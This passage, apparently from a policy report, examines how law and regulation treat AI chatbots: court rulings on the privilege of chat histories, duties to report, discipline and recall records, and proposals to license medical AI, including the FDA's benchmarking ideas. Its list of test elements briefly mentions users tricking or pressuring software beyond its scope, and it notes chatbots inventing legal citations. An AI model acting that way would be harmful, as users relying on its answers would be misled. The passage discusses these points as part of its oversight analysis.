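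| Case (all 2026) | Who used the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal court in New York | A criminal defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | No protection |
| *Warner*, federal court in Michigan | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product, but he had to name the tool |
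| *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Texas Business Court | A company with lawyers | Mostly protected after the judge read the chats |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, state trial court in New York | A defendant without a lawyer | Protected from a subpoena to OpenAI |

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), a judge in Colorado rejected the idea that using a chatbot gives up all privacy. The judge reasoned that almost all electronic communication passes through some company's systems and that chatbots are designed to encourage people to confide in them. But the judge barred Morgan from putting documents that V2X had marked confidential into mainstream chatbots, and required him to identify any tool he had already used on them.

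The Texas case is the hardest to reconcile with *Heppner*. Texas Lawbook reports that Kris Tate, whose company also had lawyers, did much the same thing as Heppner, using ChatGPT to work through a dispute that had reached the courts. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) says that all four civil rulings distinguish *Heppner* by the gap between the defendant and his lawyers. But *Warner* never mentions *Heppner*, and a represented company can have the same gap. The wording of the rules better explains the difference, since Texas protects material prepared "by or for a party". The Texas judge still ordered the company to hand over pages that were not work product and to list the discovery documents it had shared with ChatGPT.

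In the New York case, *Assini v Hayward*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the chats instead of asking the man who wrote them. Fischer (2026) followed the Colorado ruling and quashed the subpoena. An opponent can overcome New York's conditional protection by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

These rulings help only people who are preparing for litigation, not someone who asks a chatbot about a contract, a tax deduction or a lump before any dispute has arisen. None of them extends attorney–client privilege to a chatbot. They come from trial-level judges, so other courts can disagree. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of only 12 legal cases that had used chat histories.

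### Should AI conversations have a privilege of their own?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has urged lawmakers to create a legal privilege for conversations with AI. Supporters say that people will hold back from asking for help if a court can read what they wrote, and that people who can't afford a lawyer or therapist need the protection most. Above the Law's *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients in Court. It Shouldn't Be* (2026) argues that *Heppner* rewards ignorance, because a client who does no research leaves nothing for the other side to find. Heppner himself is a poor example of someone who can't afford legal help. His lawyers charged more than $3,000 an hour, according to the article, and he could have asked them to supervise his research.

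*Against an AI Privilege*, an essay by Robbins that Rakoff cited, argues that existing privileges protect relationships, not functions. Nobody proposes a privilege for calculators, though they do some of an accountant's work. A lawyer or therapist has an enforceable duty to keep secrets, while a company can change its terms of service. Private diaries have no privilege either, so typing the same thoughts into a chatbot shouldn't create one. Robbins also expects that people would use an AI privilege to hide embarrassing documents by passing them through a chatbot, and that companies would use it to avoid scrutiny of their products.

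The essay argues that confidentiality laws would be better. Legislators could limit how long companies keep sensitive conversations and how they use them, and judges could still order disclosure when a case required it. Regulators could punish companies that falsely called their chatbots "privileged". These measures would prevent many disclosures to advertisers, but they would not have helped Heppner, since prosecutors with a valid warrant could still have read his documents.

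The objections are persuasive against a privilege for every chatbot conversation, but less so against a narrow one. In 1998, Congress extended a privilege for tax advice to accountants, who were not lawyers but already had professional duties. A legislature could similarly protect conversations with a legal or health assistant if its maker accepted an enforceable duty of confidentiality. The privilege would have to belong to the user, so that the company couldn't withhold the chats of someone suing it. Even so, the privilege would deprive other people of evidence. Nippon Life, for example, based much of its case against OpenAI on what Graciela Dela Torre and ChatGPT had written to each other.

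### Duties to refuse and to report

Professionals sometimes have to act against a client's wishes. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires engineers to put public safety first and, if a client overrules them in a way that endangers life, to notify the client and any other appropriate authority. State boards enforce similar rules. AI developers also train models to refuse some requests, but a company can remove a refusal in its next update, and no engineering board can discipline it for doing so.

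An auditor must be independent of the client. Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, a firm can't audit a listed company if it also keeps that company's books. Those rules bind the auditor but not its software supplier. One developer's AI could therefore keep the books while another copy of the same model helps check them and misses the same errors. Auditors who find signs of illegal acts must also report them to the company's leadership. If the board fails to deal with a serious case, the matter must go to the Commission. An AI system that detects a suspicious payment has no such duty, although the auditor using it does.

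Therapists may have to break confidentiality to prevent violence. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognizes that a patient is a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable steps to protect the potential victim.

A mass shooting in Canada has raised the question of whether a chatbot's maker has a similar duty to warn. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account linked to a person who killed students and an education assistant in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, but a second account stayed active. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that the province and victims' families have filed dozens of negligence suits in California. If a court decided that OpenAI should have warned somebody, it would create a duty much like the therapist's. But unlike a therapist,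 a company would be judging strangers from their messages, and it might report many harmless people as a precaution.

Legislators can define narrower duties. Since January 2026 California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states that year. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a New Jersey bill that follows EPIC's model would combine privacy safeguards with a right to sue.

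### Making technology companies fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a more general remedy in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). People have to trust online companies that know a lot about them and that they can't monitor, much as patients have to trust doctors, so Balkin would give those companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The duties would be narrower than a doctor's. A company could still sell advertising, but it could not use what it knew about its users to manipulate them. Balkin also argued that the First Amendment allows more regulation of what a fiduciary does with a client's information than of what a stranger does with it.

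Claudia Haupt's *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019) bases its argument on the advice instead of the data. The law protects clients because they lack the professional's knowledge and must rely on it, and that remains true when AI supplies the advice. On this view, the case for a duty of loyalty is stronger for the free health assistant than for a social network, because people ask the assistant what to do.

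Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Many large technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that directors can't also be loyal to users if the company earns its money by exploiting users' attention and data. They compared such a company to a doctor whose main income came from letting other businesses market to patients. Few people would trust that doctor just because the law imposed a duty of loyalty. Khan and Pozen also worried that the proposal would distract legislators from changing the business model, for example through antitrust law.

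Balkin replied that directors already have to obey laws that reduce profits, so a statute could put users first where the two duties conflict. That answers the point about corporate law. The conflict is also less sharp at Anthropic and OpenAI because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people the business affects. But users can't sue to enforce that balance.

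The objection about the business model is harder to answer. A company that earns its money from commissions would interpret a vague duty of loyalty in its own favour, and users would rarely have the evidence to challenge it. For the free assistant, a ban on taking money for medical recommendations would probably do more good than a duty of loyalty. Doctors already follow such a rule, and a regulator could check compliance by reading the company's contracts with the clinics.

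## Discipline and recall: how each system removes what is dangerous

A doctor who takes illegal payments or keeps injuring patients can lose their licence to practise. If a device keeps injuring patients, its maker can correct it or take it off the market. In both cases, someone first has to notice the harm and report it to a body with the power and staff to act.

### From a complaint to a lost licence

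Boards rely mainly on complaints. In Massachusetts, staff screen each complaint against a lawyer before any formal investigation. They processed 3,773 complaints in 2025 and referred about 5% for investigation, according to The Practice's *After the Complaint* (2026). Some clients have only misunderstood what their lawyer told them, and a lawyer with a minor violation may take a course instead of facing discipline.

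If investigators find serious misconduct, they file charges, and a panel of two lawyers and one member of the public hears the case. Anyone can watch the hearing online, and the lawyer can appeal at every stage. Most states require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than a client must meet to win a malpractice suit. Penalties range from a private warning to disbarment, which revokes the lawyer's licence.

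Medical boards work similarly, though the standard of proof varies more. Investigators collect the patient's records and often ask another doctor whether the care was acceptable. If the danger is urgent, the board can suspend the licence before the hearing. Boards must report disciplinary actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that also records malpractice payments and hospitals' own sanctions. Hospitals must search it before taking on a doctor, so a doctor who loses a licence in one state can't easily hide that from a hospital in another.

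Patients can't look up a named doctor in the data bank, and federal law doesn't require licensing boards to search it. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, by Oshel and Steinbrook, reports that 32 boards had no doctors enrolled in the data bank's alert service in 2023, although the service costs only $2.50 per doctor per year.

### How often boards act

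In a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Oshel and Steinbrook counted medical boards' serious actions, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions on practice. The boards took an average of 1,245 a year from 2021 to 2023, or 0.81 for every 1,000 doctors. Ohio's rate was 1.82 and Indiana's was 0.17. The quality of doctors presumably doesn't differ that much between the two states, so most of the difference probably comes from the boards. Pennsylvania's medical board, which has almost 56,000 licensees and sued Character Technologies over "Emilie", reported 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. Late reporting may explain part of that decline.

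A low discipline rate doesn't prove that a board is lax, because nobody knows how many doctors deserve discipline. The evidence about repeated problems is more troubling. By the end of 2023, 9,837 doctors had five or more malpractice payments on record, and 75% of them had never faced any action against their licence. Insurers sometimes settle weak claims, and patients sue some specialists more than others, so the payments alone don't show incompetence. But Oshel and Steinbrook also looked at 933 doctors whose peers had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety, and found that boards had acted against only 54.1% of them.

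Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide* reports that 2,872 US lawyers were publicly disciplined in 2018, about 0.23% of the profession, while disciplinary agencies received 83,073 complaints. Almost half of those disciplined were suspended, and 631 lost their licences. WSBA (2026), the annual discipline report of Washington State's bar association, lists 18 suspensions and 7 disbarments among the 45 lawyers disciplined in 2025. State spending on discipline ranged from more than $400 per lawyer in California and Hawaii to less than $100 in Ohio and South Dakota, according to a 2023 survey cited by The Practice.

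Discipline often fails to stop lawyers' misconduct. Between a third and a half of lawyers who receive public discipline later receive it again. One Tennessee lawyer stole $5,454 from a charity for homeless people, practised for four more years before being disciplined, served a brief suspension and then offended again. Disciplined lawyers also tend to move from firms into solo or small practices, where they have less oversight and their clients may know less about the law.

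### From a malfunction to a recall

A device maker has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its product may have caused, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the agency and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker. They don't have to report malfunctions, and doctors' offices don't have to report anything. Nobody has to prove the device was at fault before filing a report.

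The FDA receives two to four million of these reports a year, according to the GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). If the maker decides on a recall, it plans whom to notify and how to fix or retrieve the device. The FDA reviews the plan, but its officials told the GAO they can't make a company adopt their changes to a recall it started itself. They also said they often skip progress reports and in-person checks because they don't have enough staff.

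The GAO examined 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The most serious recalls that the FDA had closed took an average of 632 business days, or about two and a half years. The company notifies users much earlier, so patients did not necessarily wait that long for a warning. But during that time, the FDA had not confirmed that the company had made every reasonable effort to fix or remove the device.

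| | Licensing board | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | Anyone, by complaining | Makers and hospitals, which must report some events; anyone else may |
| What someone must prove | Misconduct or unacceptable care, often by clear and convincing evidence | Nothing for a voluntary recall; a reasonable probability of serious harm or death for a compulsory one |
| How long it takes | Often years | Days or weeks to report; often years to close a recall |
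| Who learns the result | Hospitals and other boards; the public, if the discipline is public | Users of the device, and the public through FDA databases |

Companies found the problem themselves in 96% of the recalls. The equivalent in medicine would be for nearly every doctor who lost a licence to have first reported themselves to the board. The FDA has ordered only four device recalls since it gained that power in 1990, the last in 1992. The threat of an order may be enough, but relying on companies to start recalls also lets them delay. ProPublica reports that Philips received thousands of complaints about breathing machines and other devices before it began a recall, and did not notify the FDA of them.

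### What AI device recalls reveal

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events among 950 AI devices, affecting 60 of them (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors were involved in 109 of the events. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of FDA clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

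That comparison probably exaggerates how early AI devices fail, because many had reached the market only recently and there had been little time for later recalls. In their first year, 96.6% of the devices were not recalled. The more useful finding is that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

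A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes that link look less certain. The researchers found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, at a median of 458 days after authorization. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But when the researchers modelled a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

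Ren and colleagues also found that companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Standalone software may be safer, or its mistakes may be harder to notice than a broken part. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 75% of AI device recalls to software issues, but its examples include lost scans and delays in starting hardware, which have little to do with the quality of a model's conclusions.

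Companies can also correct software without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues did not count such updates. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Many of those updates were probably routine, but we can't tell from recall counts how many fixed a dangerous mistake.

### Why the reports miss bad advice

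For decades the FDA has published device reports in a database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues analysed 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of them. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports listed a death, but neither gave any reason to think the device had caused it.

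Better forms would fill some of those gaps, but reports about individual patients are a poor way to detect bad advice. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. A doctor who sees three of the 100 would have no reason to report a malfunction.

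Some bad advice leaves no sign that software was involved. If a chatbot tells someone that chest pain is a pulled muscle and the person dies at home of a heart attack, the family may never find the conversation. When a doctor follows a wrong recommendation from software, the medical record may show only the doctor's decision. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it without reporting the problem, which protects only their own patients.

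Even existing reports are hard to find, because the standard names for devices have no codes specific to AI, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains. In March 2026 the FDA launched a new reporting database, which was due to replace MAUDE in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the launch did not change what companies have to report. The new database may therefore be easier to search without containing any more reports of wrong advice. However, the FDA has since asked for comments on how to monitor generative AI after sale.

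### One doctor and one model

As a hypothetical example, suppose a doctor handles 2,000 cases a year and makes a harmful error in 2% of them, while a model handles two million cases and makes a harmful error in 1%.

| | Cases a year | Error rate | Harmful errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| One model | 2,000,000 | 1% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 doctors | 2,000,000 | 2% | 40,000 |

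The model harms 500 times as many people as the doctor does, but handling its cases would take 1,000 doctors, who together would harm twice as many people as the model. A regulator that judged the model by its total errors would shut down the safer option, but one that looked only at its error rate might leave in place a problem that injures thousands of people.

The doctors' 40,000 errors would have many causes, such as tiredness, poor training or a misread chart, while the model's errors may have only a few. Suppose 12,000 of its 20,000 errors come from one fault, such as misreading a common kidney test. Correcting that fault would leave 8,000 errors and cut the error rate from 1% to 0.4%. A medical board could not reduce errors nearly as much by disciplining one doctor. If it removed the doctor in the table, the patients would go to another doctor who probably made about as many mistakes.

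A shared fault is also harder to escape. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, who probably won't make the same mistake, but asking the same model again, even at another hospital, may produce the same wrong answer. The fault in this example causes about 33 errors a day. If it had been there from the start and nobody fixed it for 458 days, the median time to recall in the study by Ren and colleagues, it would cause about 15,000 errors.

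One correction can reach every user overnight if the company runs the model on its own servers. It won't reach copies that hospitals or other companies have downloaded unless they install it. A correction can also introduce new errors, since retraining a language model to handle kidney tests properly may change its answers about something else. It also doesn't help people who have already acted on the old advice. The company could find and warn them if it kept records of their conversations, but it may have deleted those to protect privacy.

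### What it would mean to suspend a model

A medical board can suspend a doctor to protect patients while it investigates, and those patients can usually see someone else. Suspending a model that handles two million cases a year would remove the danger from every clinic that uses it, but it would also remove the 99% of its answers that did no harm. If the clinics had come to depend on the model, patients might wait weeks for a doctor, and some would get worse in that time.

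Narrower measures would often make more sense. A company could switch off the model's advice on one drug, go back to an earlier version or require a doctor to approve each answer. Utah has already removed drugs from the list that Doctronic can renew. Boards similarly restrict doctors' licences, for example by forbidding a surgeon to perform a particular operation. Stopping the whole model is justified when nobody knows what caused the errors, or when the company can't separate the faulty function from the rest.

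A suspension would also have to specify what the company may not sell. The company could release nearly the same model under a new version number the next day, whereas a doctor remains the same person after changing jobs. The order should therefore cover the function that failed, in any version, until the company can show that the fault is gone. For the invented kidney-test fault, that would mean testing the new version on cases the old one got wrong and on ordinary cases it got right. A board may require a suspended doctor to retrain before returning to work, but it can't repeat the doctor's old cases thousands of times to check whether the retraining worked.

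### Whether penalties deter a company

Losing a licence can end a career, and malpractice insurance doesn't replace the lost income. But it rarely happens. At the rate Oshel and Steinbrook found, a doctor would have about a 2.4% chance of facing a serious action over 30 years, if the risk were the same for everyone. Research on crime generally finds that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The threat to a doctor's licence probably works best against deliberate misconduct, such as taking kickbacks.

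A company can compare a penalty with the cost of avoiding it. Suppose proper testing costs $10 million, and skipping it brings a 10% chance of a $50 million penalty. The expected penalty is $5 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip the tests. If the chance of getting caught rose to 50%, the expected penalty would be $25 million and testing would be cheaper. Better reporting can therefore strengthen deterrence without higher fines, because it makes companies more likely to be caught.

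A company that takes the threat seriously can also do more about it than a doctor can, because it can pay for more tests and better safeguards, while a doctor who is just as worried still gets tired. But shareholders pay the penalty, and the manager who cancelled the tests may have left by then. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and suggested that investors may press them to launch products too quickly. Another possible explanation is that these companies have more devices in use and more staff to find and report problems.

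Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. They have an obvious interest in moving blame away from their members, but they are right that a doctor can't retrain a vendor's model.

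Federal food and drug law can punish executives personally for their companies' violations. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, not that he intended it. The same principle applies to executives of medical device makers. But Park's fine was only $250, and prosecutors seldom bring such cases. No equivalent rule covers executives whose companies sell legal or accounting software.

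### Where there are no reports and no recalls

Even in medicine, the duties to report apply only to devices, so they leave out much of the software that advises doctors and, so far, general-purpose chatbots. Slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board list the lack of standard reporting for "near misses, bias, or adverse events" among the gaps in regulating medical AI. Sherman found that 24 of 63 medical boards had put AI on their agendas since 2023, and asked regulators whether their staff would recognize an AI-related complaint if one arrived tomorrow.

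Law, accounting and engineering have neither incident reports nor recalls for AI tools. Damien Charlotin's database of invented citations partly fills the gap in incident reporting for law, but it is one researcher's project. Audit inspectors can't make a developer correct a faulty tool for other firms, and an engineering board can't make a developer warn other engineers.

Suppose a legal chatbot tells thousands of businesses that they have two years longer to sue their suppliers than they really do. The first business to lose a claim complains to the company that runs the chatbot, which corrects the answer the same day. The company has no regulator to tell, and no rule like the FDA's requires it to contact the other businesses that received the wrong answer, including those that still have time to sue.

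## Licensing the AI system itself

Some researchers and policy groups want to fill these gaps by giving AI a licence of its own. The detailed proposals so far are about medicine. A public body would test the system before it treated patients, monitor its performance and suspend it if it became dangerous.

### Two designs for an AI licence

In November 2025 Eric Bressman and three co-authors argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that governments should license generative AI much as they license doctors and nurse practitioners. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the software would first pass "AI national board examinations" and then serve a "residency" in accredited health systems. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. A model might be licensed to read scans but not to prescribe.

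*The AI Medical Services Act*, the Cicero Institute's model bill for state legislatures, would license the company that runs the service rather than the AI model.

| | Bressman and colleagues | The model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Ideally a new federal board, with the FDA testing products before sale and state medical boards handling discipline | A new state board, separate from the medical board |
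| Test | National examinations in each area of competence | Benchmarks at least as high as the performance of a reasonably prudent human provider |
| Supervised period | A pilot in accredited health systems | A provisional licence for up to two years, with any limits the board sets |
| Renewal | Updated tests every year, plus data on clinical performance | Annual reports showing that the service still meets the benchmarks |
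| Sanctions | Probation, compulsory fixes, suspension or revocation, listed in a public database | Fines, reprimand, probation, restrictions, suspension or revocation |

Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025), Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026) make similar proposals, and the FDA has cited all three articles. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's summary of two recent studies, which recommend licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting, steps close to Bressman's sequence.

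The model bill would settle several questions that courts have left open. A licensed company would have a provider–patient relationship with anyone who reasonably relied on its service, so a patient could sue it for malpractice. It would need insurance comparable to a human specialist's and could not show patients advertisements during a consultation. Services that act on their own or under supervision would owe patients a duty of loyalty. If a company went bankrupt, it would have to transfer its patients' records to a custodian within 72 hours.

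The bill would also make it easy to enter the market. The board would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and usually another 90 days to decide. If it missed the deadline, the company could get a provisional licence for up to 90 days by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. Only one of the eleven board members would have to be a physician, and the governor could dismiss any member at any time.

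A rule that materially restricted what AI may do would need a two-thirds vote, so four members could block it. The Cicero Institute wants to stop health professions from using the board to protect their incomes, as North Carolina's dentists did with theirs. That is a fair concern, but the bill would bias the board towards permission instead of restriction. The board could still suspend one company by an ordinary majority, but it would find it harder to deal with a danger common to many companies.

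Many services would need no licence, because the bill exempts software that suggests diagnoses or treatments for non-critical conditions, even directly to patients, as long as the user is expected to decide what to do. It classifies a condition as critical or non-critical based on the information reasonably available at the time. In a case like that of Scott Winters, who had groin tenderness hours before his embolism, a company could argue that it was advising on a minor complaint. The exemption therefore depends partly on a judgment that the software may get wrong.

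### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper borrows the idea of testing competence from medical training but does not propose a licence. It is a request for early input, not policy, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

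Policy on AI devices may take years to develop. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued key guidance years after its 2021 action plan. In the meantime, the agency made policy through its decisions on individual products.

**The risk grid.** The paper suggests judging each function on two scales. According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), one scale measures how far the software directs or takes action, and has four positions. Software can give information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart problems. It can push the user towards an action, such as by strongly urging a trip to the emergency department. It can also act itself, such as by prescribing a drug,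 either under a clinician's supervision or alone.

The other scale measures how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples from the agency. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advising whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although both only provide information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. On this grid, Doctronic's renewals would move from supervised to autonomous action as Utah's pilot progressed, and a wrong renewal would do more harm with a blood thinner than with vitamin E.

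The FDA would not treat a firm instruction as mere information just because a company added "talk to your doctor". It would also consider how a conversation might develop, because a chat that begins with general facts can end with an instruction. The agency counts needless referrals as harm, so a company could not satisfy it by having the AI send every patient to hospital.

Covington points out that the paper doesn't explain which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to an established method that weighs the probability of harm against its severity. But autonomy is only a rough guide to probability. A wrong answer is more likely to hurt someone when there is less oversight, but two autonomous prescribers could occupy the same place on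 the grid even if one made a hundred times as many mistakes as the other. The grid is therefore more useful for deciding how much to test a product than for deciding whether it is safe.

**Ten things to test.** Before sale, a company would put its product through large-scale tests without patients, which the FDA calls benchmarking. The paper lists ten elements, and the company would use those that suit the product:

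| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Timely escalation, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within its scope | Whether users can trick or pressure it into other work; refusing too much also fails |
| Safety | Recognizing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
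| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, and no rush to a diagnosis |
| Clinical skill | Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clear and humane language that doesn't encourage blind trust |
| Generalizability | Reliability | Consistent answers when the tester repeats or rewords a question |
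| Generalizability | Different groups of patients | Performance across accents, dialects, literacy levels and demographic groups |
| Agentic conduct | Carrying out a plan | Noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

The company would test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not just the underlying language model. The experts who grade the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. According to Innolitics, the FDA would require the same independence of an AI grader.

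**Five ways to confirm the results.** Tests without patients can miss problems that appear in a real clinic, so the FDA is also considering five kinds of clinical evidence, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Running the product on questions or data from past patients.
2. Running it alongside real care while hiding its answers, known as shadow deployment.
3. Having trained actors consult it as patients, as medical schools do with students.
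4. Having clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Studying it prospectively in patients, sometimes in a randomized trial.

Not every product would need the last of these. For questions without a single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Software that only equals the median doctor is worse than about half of all doctors. It could still help someone who can't get an appointment, but a patient who gave up a good doctor for it would be worse off.

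The most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a product before sale if the company monitored it more closely afterwards. The company could repeat the original tests, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and look for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this approach. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it earns any money, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

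But a fault can harm patients before the company finds it. Suppose a fault produces dangerous advice in one of every 2,000 conversations, and the product handles 10,000 conversations a day. Clinicians who reviewed a random 200 a day would see the fault about once every ten days, even if they always recognized it. In that time, about 50 patients would have received the advice. Testing the product on 6,000 similar cases before sale would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault.

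Automated tests of that size are cheap, so there is little reason to skip them. The trade makes more sense for slow clinical studies of lower-risk products, provided the FDA can act quickly on what the monitoring finds, though its record on recalls is not encouraging. Lenz adds that the agency might need new legal authority for the monitoring and has been reluctant to accept such trades in practice, although its guidance already allows them for some devices.

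*GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks for clear criteria for placing a product on them. Without such criteria, two companies might describe the same product differently, or a company might design its product to fall just below a boundary. The Chamber also wants the FDA to test specific tasks and avoid broad claims of "competency", which suggest that software has a human's general ability.

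Those are good points, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce is less convincing when it objects to presuming that software for patients is riskier. The FDA is considering a higher risk rating for this software because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The provider groups that want developers held responsible also filed comments, according to Vaidya.

### How far the comparison with doctors holds

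A licensing exam protects patients only if candidates who do well on it also provide better care. Some evidence suggests that human candidates do. Norcini and colleagues (2014) found that hospital patients treated by foreign-trained doctors were less likely to die if the doctor had scored higher on a US licensing exam. An exam covers a small part of medicine, but a person who has mastered that part has usually learned much of the rest and has common sense.

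Software can do very well on an exam without those other abilities. GPT-4 passed a bar exam in 2023, and chatbots have continued to give lawyers made-up cases since then. The chatbots in the Oxford study did far better when researchers gave them complete case descriptions than when ordinary users consulted them. The exam questions may also have been in a model's training data.

Examiners can deal with much of this by writing new questions, keeping them secret and using actors who leave out symptoms unless asked. They can also set a far longer exam than any person could sit. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the AI would have to answer about 3,000 representative cases without a serious error. An AI exam can be informative, but it should be much longer than the one doctors take and should test different things.

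A licence also assumes that whoever passed the exam will be the one treating patients. A doctor's knowledge changes slowly, but a company can change its software's model, instructions and sources in an afternoon, and a supplier may update the model without telling the company. Bressman's annual tests would miss a harmful change made the day after an exam. Innolitics suggests rerunning tests every night, which would catch some unannounced changes. A regulator could also tie the licence to a particular version and require new tests before the company switched versions.

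The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential descriptions of their systems and promise to give notice of updates, but it acknowledges that developers have little incentive to do so. The model bill would require companies to keep a copy of every version for two years, including its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This would help investigators reconstruct what a patient was told. But a start-up that rents a model over the internet doesn't have the weights, so it would need its supplier's cooperation or a model of its own.

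**Supervision.** A medical resident learns from a senior doctor's corrections, while a model usually learns from them only if its developer retrains it. The supervisor may also miss the mistakes, as the trials of doctors using AI showed. An AI residency is more useful for measuring performance. In shadow deployment, doctors decide each case before they see the software's answer, so it can't influence them, and the hospital can compare the two decisions afterwards. In Utah's pilot, by contrast, doctors judge a recommendation that the software has already made.

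Under the model bill, the board could require doctors to review a set number of cases and could limit how many patients a service treats, or where it treats them. The limits on numbers and locations would not apply to certain patients, including those with life-threatening or multiple chronic conditions, who consent and have a doctor's referral or attestation. The exception is for patients who badly need care, but a mistake may also hurt these patients most.

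The company that sells an AI system would worry about losing the licence, because a suspension would stop its income. Making the sanction last is harder. A small company could close after losing its licence, and another could apply to offer the same model. The model bill requires background checks on anyone who owns at least 10% of an applicant, but the new company might have different owners. Bressman's public database of disciplined models would help, because it would track the model from company to company. Hospitals could also stop using a model without waiting for a regulator, just as they can withdraw a doctor's permission to operate.

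### Who would have the power to issue it

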